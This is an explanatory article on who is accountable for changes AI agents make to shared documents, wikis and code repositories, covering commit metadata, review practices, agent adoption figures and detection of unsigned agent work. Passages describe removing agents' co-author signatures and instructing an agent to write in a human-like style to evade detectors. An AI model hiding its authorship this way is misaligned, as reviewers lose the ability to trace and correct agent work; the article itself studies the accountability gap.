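# From AI autocomplete to agents that edit and publish shared work: who is accountable for a change

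## How shared work records who made a change

Shared work is text or code that several people can change, such as a team's online document, an encyclopedia article or a program's source code. The software that holds it usually keeps a history that lists each change with a time and a name. People use that history to undo mistakes and to find someone who can explain a change. The designers of these systems could assume that a human was making the changes under nearly every name. AI agents, meaning AI models that receive a goal and tools and choose and carry out the steps themselves, now make changes too, often through a person's account. Whether anyone can answer for an agent's change depends first on what the history contains, and it contains less than most readers assume.

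### One small edit in three places

A colleague might change a program's version number from 0.1.0 to 0.1.1 in a release plan that the team keeps as a shared online document, in a service such as Google Docs. When the service saves the edit, it adds an entry to the document's version history, a list of its earlier states. The entry shows the time and the name on the colleague's account (the login under which a platform records an action). Anyone with editing rights can open the entry, see the new digit and restore the old text. The service groups edits into versions automatically, so a single entry may include several people's typing, and the entry has no field for explaining the change. If the owner lets anyone with the link edit the document, the history doesn't name visitors who edit without logging in.

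On a wiki, a site whose readers can edit its pages, making the same correction is more deliberate. The editor changes the digit on the page about the program, types a short summary ("new release") and presses a button to publish. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, then stores a new revision of the whole page and lists it in the page's edit history with the time, the account name and the summary. Readers can compare any two revisions. On most Wikipedia pages the edit goes live at once. Other editors may check it afterwards, and one who disagrees can restore the earlier text with another edit, which is also listed in the history.

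Programmers keep code in a repository, which stores files and their past states, and most manage it with a free program called Git. A saved set of changes is called a commit. *Viewing the Commit History*, a chapter of Git's online handbook, uses this edit as its example: in March 2008 Scott Chacon changed 0.1.0 to 0.1.1 in one file of a small demonstration project called simplegit. The log entry gives Chacon's name and email address, the date and time to the second, the message "Change version number", and a long identifying code that begins ca82a6d. Git can also print the old line above the new one.

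### Author, committer, trailer, signature

Git stores two names for each change, though that log entry shows only one. The author is the person who originally wrote the work, and the committer is the person who last applied it. They differ when, for example, a volunteer sends a correction to a project and a core member applies it, in which case both get credit.

The user's own computer supplies the author and committer names in a Git commit as text. According to the manual for Git's commit command, each is by convention a personal name, "the name by which other humans refer to you", but Git doesn't require any particular form or use the name for authentication. One command option lets a user name somebody else as the author, and another copies the author from an earlier commit. A writer for freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes a case in which someone called Jen logged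 in to GitHub, a widely used host for Git repositories, with her own credentials and uploaded a commit. GitHub displayed it under the writer's name, with a link to the writer's profile. Jen's login established that she had permission to upload, but it did not verify the names in the commit.

A commit message can also end with trailers, which are labelled lines such as "Signed-off-by", "Reviewed-by" or "Co-authored-by", each followed by a name. Projects use them to name people for whom Git has no field. A trailer is part of the message, so whoever writes the message can put any name there. The manual for trailers shows how a user can set Git to add a "Signed-off-by" line automatically, with the name from the user's settings, so the line can appear without the user consciously adding it.

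A cryptographic signature is harder to fake than the name on a commit. The signer's software creates it from the commit and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly this content. Git's *Signing Your Work* shows the simplegit project's log with a column for signatures. A newer commit is marked G, for a good signature, while Chacon's change of version number is marked N, for no signature. His name on that change comes from his computer's settings, and readers have to trust that it is accurate.

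A valid commit signature is good evidence that a certain key was used, but other evidence is needed to show who or what used it and whether a person had read the change. GitHub labels a commit "Verified" when it can check the signature. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that when the author and the committer are different people, the signature does not guarantee that the author consented. GitHub downgrades such a commit to "Partially verified" only if the author has turned on a stricter mode, which is off by default. GitHub also signs commits that people make through its website with its own key, and it accepts signatures from bots.

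### From proposal to merge

Chacon could change his own demonstration project directly. In a project with many contributors, a contributor would more often submit the new version number through a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. A branch is a separate line of work on the same files. The contributor makes a branch, commits the new number there and opens the pull request. Automated checks run the program's tests, and colleagues comment on particular lines. Someone then merges the branch, and 0.1.1 becomes part of the version everybody shares.

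A reviewer may approve a pull request after the comments and before the merge. In GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, the reviewer opens the list of changed files, looks at the changes, selects "Approve" and submits the review. People cannot approve their own pull requests. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, an approval "signals that the changes are ready to merge".

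A project can require a set number of approvals before any merge into an important branch. What an approval shows to someone who later relies on the record depends on the project's settings, which are described in GitHub's *About protected branches*. GitHub stores the exact set of changes that the reviewer approved, so it can detect whether a contributor added something afterwards. The project can choose whether such additions cancel the approval, and whether someone other than the last contributor must approve the newest changes. Administrators are exempt from the requirements unless the project decides otherwise. A project can also let GitHub merge a pull request automatically once it has met every condition, in which case nobody presses the merge button at that moment.

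GitHub has no comparable record of what a reviewer understood. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of the documentation and contract terms of AI coding tools, notes that an approval records only that a party with authority performed an action that the platform stores as an approval. This was true long before AI tools. The paper cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft in which only 14 per cent concerned defects, while 29 per cent proposed improvements to the code. It also cites a study of a review process in which over 80 per cent of changes went through at most one round of comments. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a careful reader of sound code also has little to say. Research on three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK) provides stronger evidence. Components whose changes had passed with little review participation, including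 some changes approved without any discussion, had more defects after release. This is a correlation, but it suggests that approvals that look identical in the record can involve very different amounts of checking.

### The person behind the account

All of these systems rest on the assumption that an account stands for a person, and that an entry under the account means the person intended the change. Git's manual comes about as close as anything to stating this assumption, in its line about what "other humans" call you. The assumption was never strictly true, because people share passwords and some approve changes they have not read. But it worked well enough, because the person named could usually say what had happened.

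The first widely used AI writing and coding tools suggested text or code that changed nothing until a person accepted it, so the record still named the person who chose to make the edit. If such a tool had proposed "0.1.1" to Chacon in 2008, he would have seen the digits, accepted them with a keystroke and committed the file, and the log entry would have been the same. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft of guidance for contributors, also treats the human as the author of larger pieces of code, such as a function that an AI tool drafted and the human selected, edited, reviewed and integrated. That test requires more than a keystroke, and plenty of people have accepted suggestions they barely read. But even a careless acceptance is an edit by someone who saw the suggestion and could have refused it.

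### Five questions about a change

A single name in a log can stand for several roles, which different people or programs may fill. Five questions separate these roles: who asked for the change, who wrote it, whose account recorded it, who checked it, and who decided to accept it. Each of the three kinds of record provides better evidence for some of these questions than for others.

| Question | Shared document | Wiki page | Code repository with pull requests |
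|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the change? | No field | The summary, if the editor mentions it | The description, if the contributor mentions it |
| Who wrote it? | Readers infer it from the account | Readers infer it from the account | The author field, which the user's computer fills in |
| Whose account recorded it? | The name on the version | The name on the revision | The account that opened the pull request |
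| Who checked it? | No field | On most pages, only later editors, if they leave a trace | The approval, if there is one |
| Who decided to accept it? | The same account, by typing | The same account, by publishing | The account that merged it, or a rule that merges automatically |

The gaps in the log mattered little while the editor was human. The log only had to identify who typed the new version number, because that person generally knew who had wanted the change and whether a colleague had reviewed it, and would say so if asked.

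### What it takes to be accountable

Attribution is a record of who or what made a change. Accountability requires much more. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much of the literature on government uses his definition. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

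Bovens was writing about European Union officials, but the parts of his account apply easily to shared code. Suppose a contributor raises the version number before the release is ready. The contributor is the actor, and the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, are the forum. They ask why the number changed and hear the answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they can reverse the commit or withdraw the contributor's right to merge. They may do neither, since for Bovens consequences need only be possible. Without that possibility, the actor is only handing over information. Consequences can also be informal, such as damage to a reputation.

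He also separates accountability from transparency. Anyone can read a public wiki's edit history, which helps, but this does not oblige the editor to explain anything to anyone in particular. Accountability also involves explaining actions after the fact, so a forum that meets weeks later depends on whatever evidence has survived. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, begins his description of accountability with establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. An accountability gap exists where the record and the rules together do not identify anyone who both decided on a change and can answer for it.

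### Bots that follow rules

Programs were editing shared work long before AI agents arrived. A dependency updater such as Dependabot, for example, watches the outside packages a program relies on. When a new release of one comes out, the updater changes the number in the file that lists the required versions and opens a pull request. Such bots became common. Farrag and Saber cite one survey that found bots in 93 of 351 popular GitHub projects (26 per cent), and another of 2,904 JavaScript projects that found 65 per cent of Dependabot's security pull requests were accepted. Wikipedia also has bots, which fix links or revert vandalism from their own accounts once the community has approved the task.

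These bots broke the assumption that an account stands for a person, but people could manage this because the account was openly a machine's and the task was narrow enough for the bot's operator to describe beforehand what kind of edit it would make. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the program and gives it access. All five questions could still be answered. When a dependency updater raises a version number, the project that installed it has asked for every edit of that type. The program writes the line, and the edit is recorded under the program's own account. A maintainer usually checks the pull request and decides whether to merge it. No one approves each edit by a wiki bot, so the community approves the task in advance.

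Farrag and Saber note that under GitHub's terms of service, a human sets up a machine account and accepts the terms on its behalf, and the account's owner remains ultimately responsible for what it does. This arrangement depended on operators being willing to label their bots, because a bot's pull request has the same form as a person's. If the operator had run the updater under a personal login, the history would have shown the new version number as that person's own work.

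## How AI tools moved from suggesting text to making changes themselves

Between 2021 and 2026, AI tools for programmers went from finishing a line of code to carrying out whole tasks and, in some companies, starting tasks without a new request. At each step, a single human decision covered more of the work. The shift has gone furthest in programming, which also has the best records of it. Tools for office documents and wikis have followed.

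### From a keystroke to a paste

Sentence completion in email was the forerunner of AI tools that make changes themselves. In 2018 Google added Smart Compose to Gmail. Smart Compose showed the likely end of a sentence in grey, and the writer pressed a key to accept it or kept typing. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, did the same for code. It used the text around the cursor to suggest a line or a short block. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* recalls that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this way of working "tab tab tab", after the key that accepts a suggestion.

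The models of the time could not have done much more. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, cite a 2021 test of small Python problems, half of which have a reference solution of seven lines or fewer. An OpenAI model built for code solved 28.8 per cent of the problems.

Chat tools, which spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, produce longer pieces of code than autocomplete does. The programmer describes a problem in ordinary language and receives a function or a whole file, usually with an explanation. The chat program cannot reach the project's files, so a person still has to copy the code into the project and commit it. One paste may add a hundred lines, and the programmer may have read only a few of them.

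Having to copy AI-suggested code by hand may have limited how much code engineers produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when the company's model Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. The models also improved during those months, so the end of copying can't explain the whole increase.

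### Agents in the programmer's own files

Agents that work inside an editor or a command window removed the need to copy the AI's suggestions into files by hand. Examples include Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The programmer writes a request such as "prepare the 0.1.1 release". The agent searches the project for the old version number, edits each file that contains it, runs the tests, reads any errors and tries again. The result is a set of edited files on the programmer's own computer.

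At first these agents often stopped to ask permission, for example before running a command. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, interviewed two members of the Claude Code team on stage in July 2026 (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison 2026). Cat Wu remembered reading every permission prompt carefully in the early days and often refusing. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar could hardly remember pressing "allow". Both now use what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which automated checks replace most of the prompts.

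This meant that programmers decided on a finished set of edits instead of each action. They can read the edits before committing them, but Claude Code can also commit and upload code itself, so programmers who want to review the edits first have to require it. People had reason to stop requiring this review as the models improved. In mid-2024, the best models fixed about a third of the 500 real software problems in a test called SWE-bench Verified, and Gradient Institute puts the figure two years later at roughly 95 per cent.

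### Agents that return a pull request

A background agent works away from the programmer's computer and returns a pull request. Cognition announced one called Devin in March 2024. In May 2025, GitHub launched Copilot's coding agent, OpenAI launched Codex and Google launched Jules. Claude Code can also produce pull requests. A maintainer assigns Copilot an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. In a typical case shown in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), Copilot received an issue, wrote the code and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent made another commit and replied.

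The person therefore decides twice, when assigning the task and when merging the result. Nobody approves the many actions in between. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collects 635,886 sessions, each one continuous run of an agent, from GitHub's platform for background agents between May 2025 and September 2026. Nearly all used Copilot's agent. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls, such as viewing a file, editing one or running a command. These steps appear only in the session's log, not in the pull request, which contains the result.

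People come back while the work is under way. About half of sessions began on an existing pull request, most often because someone mentioned the agent in a comment or review. Assigned issues account for 18 per cent, and prompts typed into GitHub's website, app or other tools for about 19 per cent. According to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), since 5 August 2025 GitHub has had the agent act only on comments that explicitly mention @copilot. This restriction makes it easier to tell who asked for a revision.

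One person usually decides whether to merge an agent's changes. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. In 78.9 per cent of them, a single developer read the agent's code, made any necessary fixes and handled the merge, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) covers a similar period and finds that 24.2 per cent of agent pull requests received a formal review. Developers can read code closely without filing a review, so the other three quarters may still have been read. But where those pull requests were merged, the merge may be the only record of a human decision.

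### Agents with a standing instruction

People could give an agent a task from team chat quite early. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes Devin taking tasks through the chat service Slack or a web page. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released for Slack in the summer of 2026, also accepts standing instructions, which it follows for as long as the channel exists. In Willison's interview, Wu gives the example of telling it to watch every bug report in a channel, open a pull request to fix each bug, and notify the engineer who last worked on that code. A colleague who then complains in that channel that the program still displays version 0.1.0 sets the agent to work, perhaps without meaning to.

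Unlike a dependency updater's narrow rule, "fix every bug report" commits the team to changes whose cause, content and size it doesn't yet know.

Whether a person looks at a change again before it is merged depends on the company and even on the file. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, states in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that an internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of the company's code while human engineers own the final approval. Wu describes a less uniform practice, in which a named engineer must approve changes to the most critical parts of Claude Code, but an agent does the whole review for some outer parts. In those cases, the last person to make a specific decision may be whoever wrote the instruction in the channel.

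Work of this kind was still rare on public GitHub projects. In Richards and colleagues' data, about 2 per cent of sessions started from a failed automated run or from an alert about security, quality or test coverage. Scheduled starts were part of a remaining 0.1 per cent. A further 10.8 per cent came through Copilot chat, outside services such as Slack, or GitHub's interface for programs, and either a person or a program could have started those. The dataset does not cover private company projects, where Claude Tag does most of its work.

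### The five questions at each step

| Question | Inline completion | Chat | Agent in the editor | Background agent | Agent with a standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the change? | The person typing | The person who put the question | The person who wrote the request | The person who assigned the task | Whoever set the instruction; someone else's message may trigger it |
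| Who wrote it? | The person, with lines from the tool | The tool, with the person's adaptations | The agent | The agent, sometimes with human fixes | The agent |
| Whose account recorded it? | The person's | The person's | Usually the person's | A bot's (Copilot, Devin) or the person's (Codex, Cursor, Claude Code) | Whichever account the operator supplied |
| Who checked it? | The person, while typing | The person, if they read before pasting | The person, if they read before committing | Usually one developer | A person or another agent |
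| Who decided to accept it? | The person, with a keystroke | The person, by pasting | The person, by committing, unless the agent commits | The person who merges | The person who merges, or a rule set in advance |
| **What one decision covers** | A line or short block | A function or file | A set of edits | A task | Every future task of a certain kind |

As each decision covers more work, people also make it earlier. Someone who accepts a completion can already see the text, but someone who assigns a task agrees to it before the code exists and can approve the actual change only when it is merged. With a standing instruction, a person may agree before anyone knows there is a problem to fix. If the merge is also automatic, nobody ever approves that particular change, although someone did approve the arrangement that produced it.

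### How many changes agents make

The main public measure is AIDev, a dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub that Hao Li and two colleagues at Queen's University in Canada compile. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes the first release, which held 456,535 pull requests up to 22 June 2025. Codex had opened 411,621 of them within about five weeks of its launch. One developer submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, nearly as many as the 176 they had written without agents over three years. The total had reached 932,791 by 1 August, and the fourth version of the dataset has 2.7 million pull requests up to November 2025.

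These numbers are out of date, and they were too low even at the time. AIDev's compilers search for marks that agents leave, such as a branch name that starts with "codex/" or a line naming Claude as co-author, so they miss agents that leave no mark. They also cover only public projects. GitHub counted about 4 million agent pull requests in September 2025, according to figures from The Information that DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub'ı vurdu* repeats. That is more than AIDev had gathered in total by November. The count for March 2026 was over 17 million.

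GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026, according to its yearly report, Octoverse 2026, which it published on 28 October and which @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* summarises in Japanese. More than 40 per cent of them began as an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March. For comparison, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported that users merged 43.2 million pull requests of every kind in a month of 2025. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an outside tracker that looks for signs of agents in public projects, found them on 32.5 per cent of the pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September.

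The share of agent changes that people accept has risen too. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than those from human developers. By September 2026, 90 per cent of agent-started pull requests on GitHub were merged into the shared version within two weeks, compared with about 86 per cent of other pull requests, @IT reports. The agents' rate was 83 per cent in February. Either better code or less careful review could explain the rise, and the merge rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

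Many of AIDev's 932,791 pull requests come from small projects. Only 33,596 (under 4 per cent) belonged to projects with more than 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. In a project with one developer, the same person requests a change, checks it and decides whether to accept it, so there is little doubt about who should answer questions about it. The shift has been smaller in projects that many people share, but still fast. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that, in the projects it tracked, commits marked as an AI tool's work grew from 1.6 per cent of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026.

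The best open logs cover a small part of agents' work. GitHub displays the sessions of Copilot's agent on public projects, so Richards and colleagues could collect them. In their sample, the number of sessions per day peaked at about 3,000 in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September. In the week to 25 October, Amplifying counted roughly 13,000 pull requests from Copilot's agent and 1.6 million from Claude Code. When Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, its log stays there unless the developer shares it.

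### Thirty thousand merges a day

Anthropic has gone further than any other company with published figures. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged, and by May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, a company post of 13 October 2026, reports that merges per day had grown more than tenfold and that the system for storing code had become the biggest bottleneck in development. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) puts Anthropic's merges at about 2,500 a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, or about one every three seconds.

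Git could not keep up. It gives each user a full copy of a project's history so that people can work offline, but most of its users at Anthropic are agents that are always online. The history of the company's main branch had reached almost 100 gigabytes, and its automated jobs fetched code about 25 million times a day. Seven people, working with Claude, built a replacement called Scion and moved the company onto it in five months. With Scion, agents fetch only the files they need from a central server, and a separate index shows who last changed each line.

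The post also says, in a passage quoted by the newsletter Second Thoughts, that the Scion team still reviews every change to its own system, but examines what the change is for instead of reading every line. The time required may explain this approach. Spending one minute on each of 30,000 changes would take 500 hours a day. A company with hundreds of engineers could find those hours, but a reviewer who can judge a change's purpose in a minute can't check much code in that time.

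Anthropic merges thousands of changes in parallel because it can't make each one wait in a single queue. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* explains that the company has focused on automated tests that run after the merge and before the software goes into use. If changes conflict, Claude repairs them. A merge in such a system is therefore weaker evidence that anyone had finished checking the change. The Scion team has also set instances of Claude to monitor the health of individual components from Slack channels, so some work there starts when an agent detects a fault.

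Few organisations work like this. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic acknowledges using far more AI computation than other firms could realistically pay for. Code uploads to GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, rose by only 50 per cent in a year. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a software company that set out to double its output with AI and slightly exceeded that goal. Anthropic expects other companies to run into the limits of Git within six to twelve months. That may be too soon for firms with ordinary budgets, but GitHub's sixfold rise between March and September suggests that other companies are moving towards those limits.

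### Documents and wikis

Office software has taken the same steps, though its history is shorter. In 2023 Google and Microsoft added buttons to their word processors that drafted a passage for the user to insert or discard. In September 2025 Microsoft announced an agent mode for Word and Excel that carries out a request in several steps inside the file. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a package that connects Claude to Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and accounting programs, with ready-made routines for payroll, invoices and the monthly closing of the books (Releasebot, *Anthropic Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). The user hands over the whole monthly closing, much as a maintainer hands over an issue.

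A shared document has no equivalent of the pull request unless its editors use tracked suggestions. An agent with editing rights changes the text directly. If it works through a colleague's login, the version history lists the colleague in the same way whether they typed the sentence, clicked a button to accept it, or were away when an automated routine added it.

AI agents could edit wikis without any new feature, because MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, has long had an interface that bots use to save edits, and an agent with an account can use it too. Edits to most Wikipedia pages appear without prior review, so the last human decision before readers see an agent's edit is the operator's decision to start the agent, unless the operator asks to see the text first.

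## How agents sign their changes, and how many go unsigned

Whether an agent's name appears in the log with its change depends mostly on the tool and how the developer set it up. Some coding agents commit under their own account. Others commit under the developer's name, and either add a trailer with the tool's name or add nothing. Users can often change these settings, so a log entry with only a person's name is weak evidence that a person wrote the change.

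### The same edit from six tools

When a developer asks Copilot's background agent to change code, the commit lists Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. The commit message also links to the log of the agent's session.

Claude Code records the same two names in opposite roles. It commits under the developer's account, so the developer appears as the author, and it ends the commit message with the trailer "Co-Authored-By: Claude". A reader who applies Git's definitions would conclude that the agent wrote the first change and only helped with the second, although each agent may have done all the work on its change.

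Devin and Google's Jules commit from bot accounts. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) identify these commits by the author names devin-ai-integration and google-labs-jules. These names show that an agent did the work but not who asked for it. Devin's pull requests partly make up for this because their standard description links to the session (Ghaleb, 2026, *AgenTag*). Cursor's agent uses the name cursoragent, which appears in 92.5 per cent of the Cursor pull requests that Ghaleb studied.

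OpenAI's Codex puts the least in the commit log. It commits under the developer's GitHub login, and according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), its commits looked exactly like human work until early 2026. OpenAI then added an optional trailer. In OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, a template for Codex's settings file, the trailer takes effect only if the user has turned on a separate feature, and an empty value disables it. The template's example of a custom value is a person's name, "Jane Doe". A later Chinese version, OpenAI's *示例配置*, no longer lists the setting in that part of the file, but the option may still exist because the template doesn't cover all of Codex's settings, only most of them.

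Developers who want a clearer log can change the author name themselves. Tietze (2026), in *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail*, adds a few lines to the settings file so that Codex commits under the name "Codex" with an OpenAI address, while developers' own commits keep their names. Tietze recommends this for teams whose agents make many small commits that people review together later.

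| Tool | Author in the log | What names the agent by default |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's background agent | Copilot | The author field; the person who set the task is co-author |
| Devin | A bot account | The author field |
| Google Jules | A bot account | The author field |
| Cursor's agent | Usually cursoragent | The author field or a trailer |
| Claude Code | The developer | A co-author trailer |
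| Codex | The developer | Nothing, unless the user switches the trailer on |

Agents also leave traces outside their commits. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub in October 2025 for traces of more than thirty tools. They found about 2.1 million matches for branch names that begin with "codex/", but only 305 for commits that name the address codex@openai.com. For Claude Code the pattern was reversed, with 2.7 million matches for its usual address in commits and about 20,700 for "claude/" branches. The branch name belongs to the pull request, so a reader who looks up a line of code in the commit history won't see it. For Kiro, another coding agent, the search found 42,200 matches for its settings folder and no common mark on commits. A settings folder shows that someone set up the tool in a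 project, but not which changes the tool made.

### Turning the signature off

Horikawa and colleagues point out that Claude Code's users can replace its trailer with any text, and that Cursor's users and administrators can turn its trailer off. Removing Claude Code's signature has also become easier. VelvetShark, a personal website, explains that users of older versions have to change three settings, one each for the commit trailer, a line in the pull request description and a link to the session. Since version 2.1.281, a single setting is enough, though older commits keep their trailers.

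The website promises readers that "your commits will be 100% yours again" and that they won't have to explain the AI co-author to their team. Someone may want that without meaning to deceive anyone, because they have read every line and feel that the work is theirs. But a colleague who reads the log later can't tell that person from one who removed the trailer to hide that they had never read the code.

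Default settings also affect how often agents sign their changes. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the default for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Such a change could sharply raise or lower the number of signed commits even if people used the tool exactly as before.

### How much agent work is unsigned

Measuring unsigned work requires a project whose members know who wrote everything. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which agents turned a long published proof in quantum computing theory into 126,367 lines of computer-checkable code. Agents wrote all the code and made every commit. People set the goals, decided what to do when the code and the published proof disagreed, and checked the final result.

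By 24 June 2026, the project's history had 2,778 commits. Accounts named after agents had made 464 of them, and another 324 carried a trailer that named an agent. These 788 commits are 28.4 per cent of the total. The other 1,990 look like the work of the people whose names they carry.

This happened because, in the early months, the agents ran on the researchers' own computers and used the Git settings already there. The team gave the agents their own identities and trailers only later. Agents also posted 782 replies to code review comments under people's accounts. An outsider who read those discussions would think a person had considered each objection. This is a single project, and its team was still building the agent system during the work, so its percentage may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that most of a project's agent work can go unsigned without anyone trying to hide it.

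Codex commits went unsigned even more often. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) examined 6,774 merged agent pull requests from popular projects, 2,834 of them from Codex. Fewer than 2 per cent of the Codex commits carried any marker, so the researchers had to leave Codex out of their count of agent-written commits. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, before Codex had an optional trailer. The share of marked commits may have grown since then, but probably only among users who turned the trailer on.

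Ghaleb searched 6,618 pull requests in the AIDev dataset that researchers had classed as human, looking for explicit signs of AI such as a trailer naming a tool or a link to an agent's session. He found them in 334, or 5.0 per cent. The developers had disclosed the AI's part, but the researchers missed it because they classified pull requests by account. Ghaleb's search couldn't detect agent use that left no sign, so the true share is at least 5 per cent.

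Because tools differ so much in what they sign, counts of signed work are largely counts of Claude Code's work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports AI markers on 24.5 per cent of 106,279 commits to the files that give agents their instructions. Of the projects with any AI-marked commit among their latest 100 commits, 88 per cent had one from Claude. Horikawa and colleagues' data also skew towards Claude Code, which made about 83 per cent of the agent commits they identified. They excluded Codex because they couldn't recognise its commits with their method.

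A signature can also give an agent too much credit. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests went through further changes, such as bug fixes. The trailer is the same whether a person rewrote half the code or none of it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) use the term "agent-attributed" code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* because their labels come from information about the pull request, not from knowledge of who wrote the lines.

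People sometimes disagree about whether AI wrote an unsigned change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. Its commits carried no agent signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The maintainer's suspicion is understandable given the size of the change, but the log doesn't show who was right. Researchers have tried to find out whether AI use can be identified from the writing itself.

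### Identifying an agent by its writing

AgenTag is Ghaleb's system for recognising which agent produced a pull request, or whether a person did. Ghaleb built it from AIDev's 6,618 human pull requests and 33,580 from five agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It uses four kinds of evidence:

- the title and description of the pull request
- the commit messages
- the added code
- 41 measurements, such as the length of the description and how evenly the change is spread over the files

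Ghaleb first removed the signatures, because a system that can read "Co-Authored-By: Claude" doesn't need to infer which agent wrote the change. He deleted trailers, then links and standard text that tools insert, and finally the tools' names wherever they appeared as words. A language model then turned the remaining text into lists of numbers, and Ghaleb trained a small network to place pull requests from the same agent close together. AgenTag assigns a new pull request to the agent whose examples lie nearest on average. If none is near, it can report an unknown agent.

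Ghaleb measures accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the system's answers for a group that are right with the share of the group it finds. AgenTag averaged 0.96 across the five agents, with common agents given more weight. It scored 0.98 for Codex and Copilot but only 0.56 for Claude Code, for which it had just 458 examples. It scored 0.89 at telling agents from people, on samples with equal numbers of each.

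Most of the evidence came from how the agents described their work. Copilot began 97 per cent of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Codex's median commit message was 35 characters long, compared with 231 for Claude Code, not counting its trailer. The code helped much less. AgenTag scored 0.85 at separating agents from people using only the title and description, and 0.65 using only the code. Research on human programmers found the reverse, that coding style is the best clue to who they are.

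Ghaleb also tested whether AgenTag was just recognising certain kinds of project. He kept only the 810 projects that had both human and agent pull requests, gave the system only titles and descriptions, and tested it on projects it had not seen in training. The score fell only to 0.81. A second check used the human pull requests that openly mentioned AI, though AgenTag had no access to those mentions. Of the human pull requests it rated most agent-like, 39 per cent contained one, compared with 5 per cent overall. This is good evidence that AgenTag detects real agent work. The remaining 61 per cent could be unsigned agent work or the work of people who write tidy, structured descriptions, and Ghaleb could not tell which.

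Ghaleb notes that a developer could also use a project's instruction file to tell an agent to write in a plain, human-like style. This takes less effort than altering the tool.

### Why many flags are wrong

A detector that does well on equal numbers of human and agent changes can do much worse on a real project, where agent changes may be rare. Suppose a project has 100 commits by agents and 900 by people, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the agَents' commits but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones. It flags 90 agent commits and 45 human ones, so one in three of its flags is wrong.

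The same detector gives very different results as the agents' share changes:

| Agents' share of 1,000 commits | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors of agent commits at the share of such commits they found in real projects. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub projects over three periods: before AI assistants, after assistants but before agents, and from June 2025 to August 2026. They removed the signatures from the recent agent commits and trained several detectors to tell them from human commits of the same period. They always tested the detectors on projects not used to train them, and agents had signed 5.9 per cent of the test commits.

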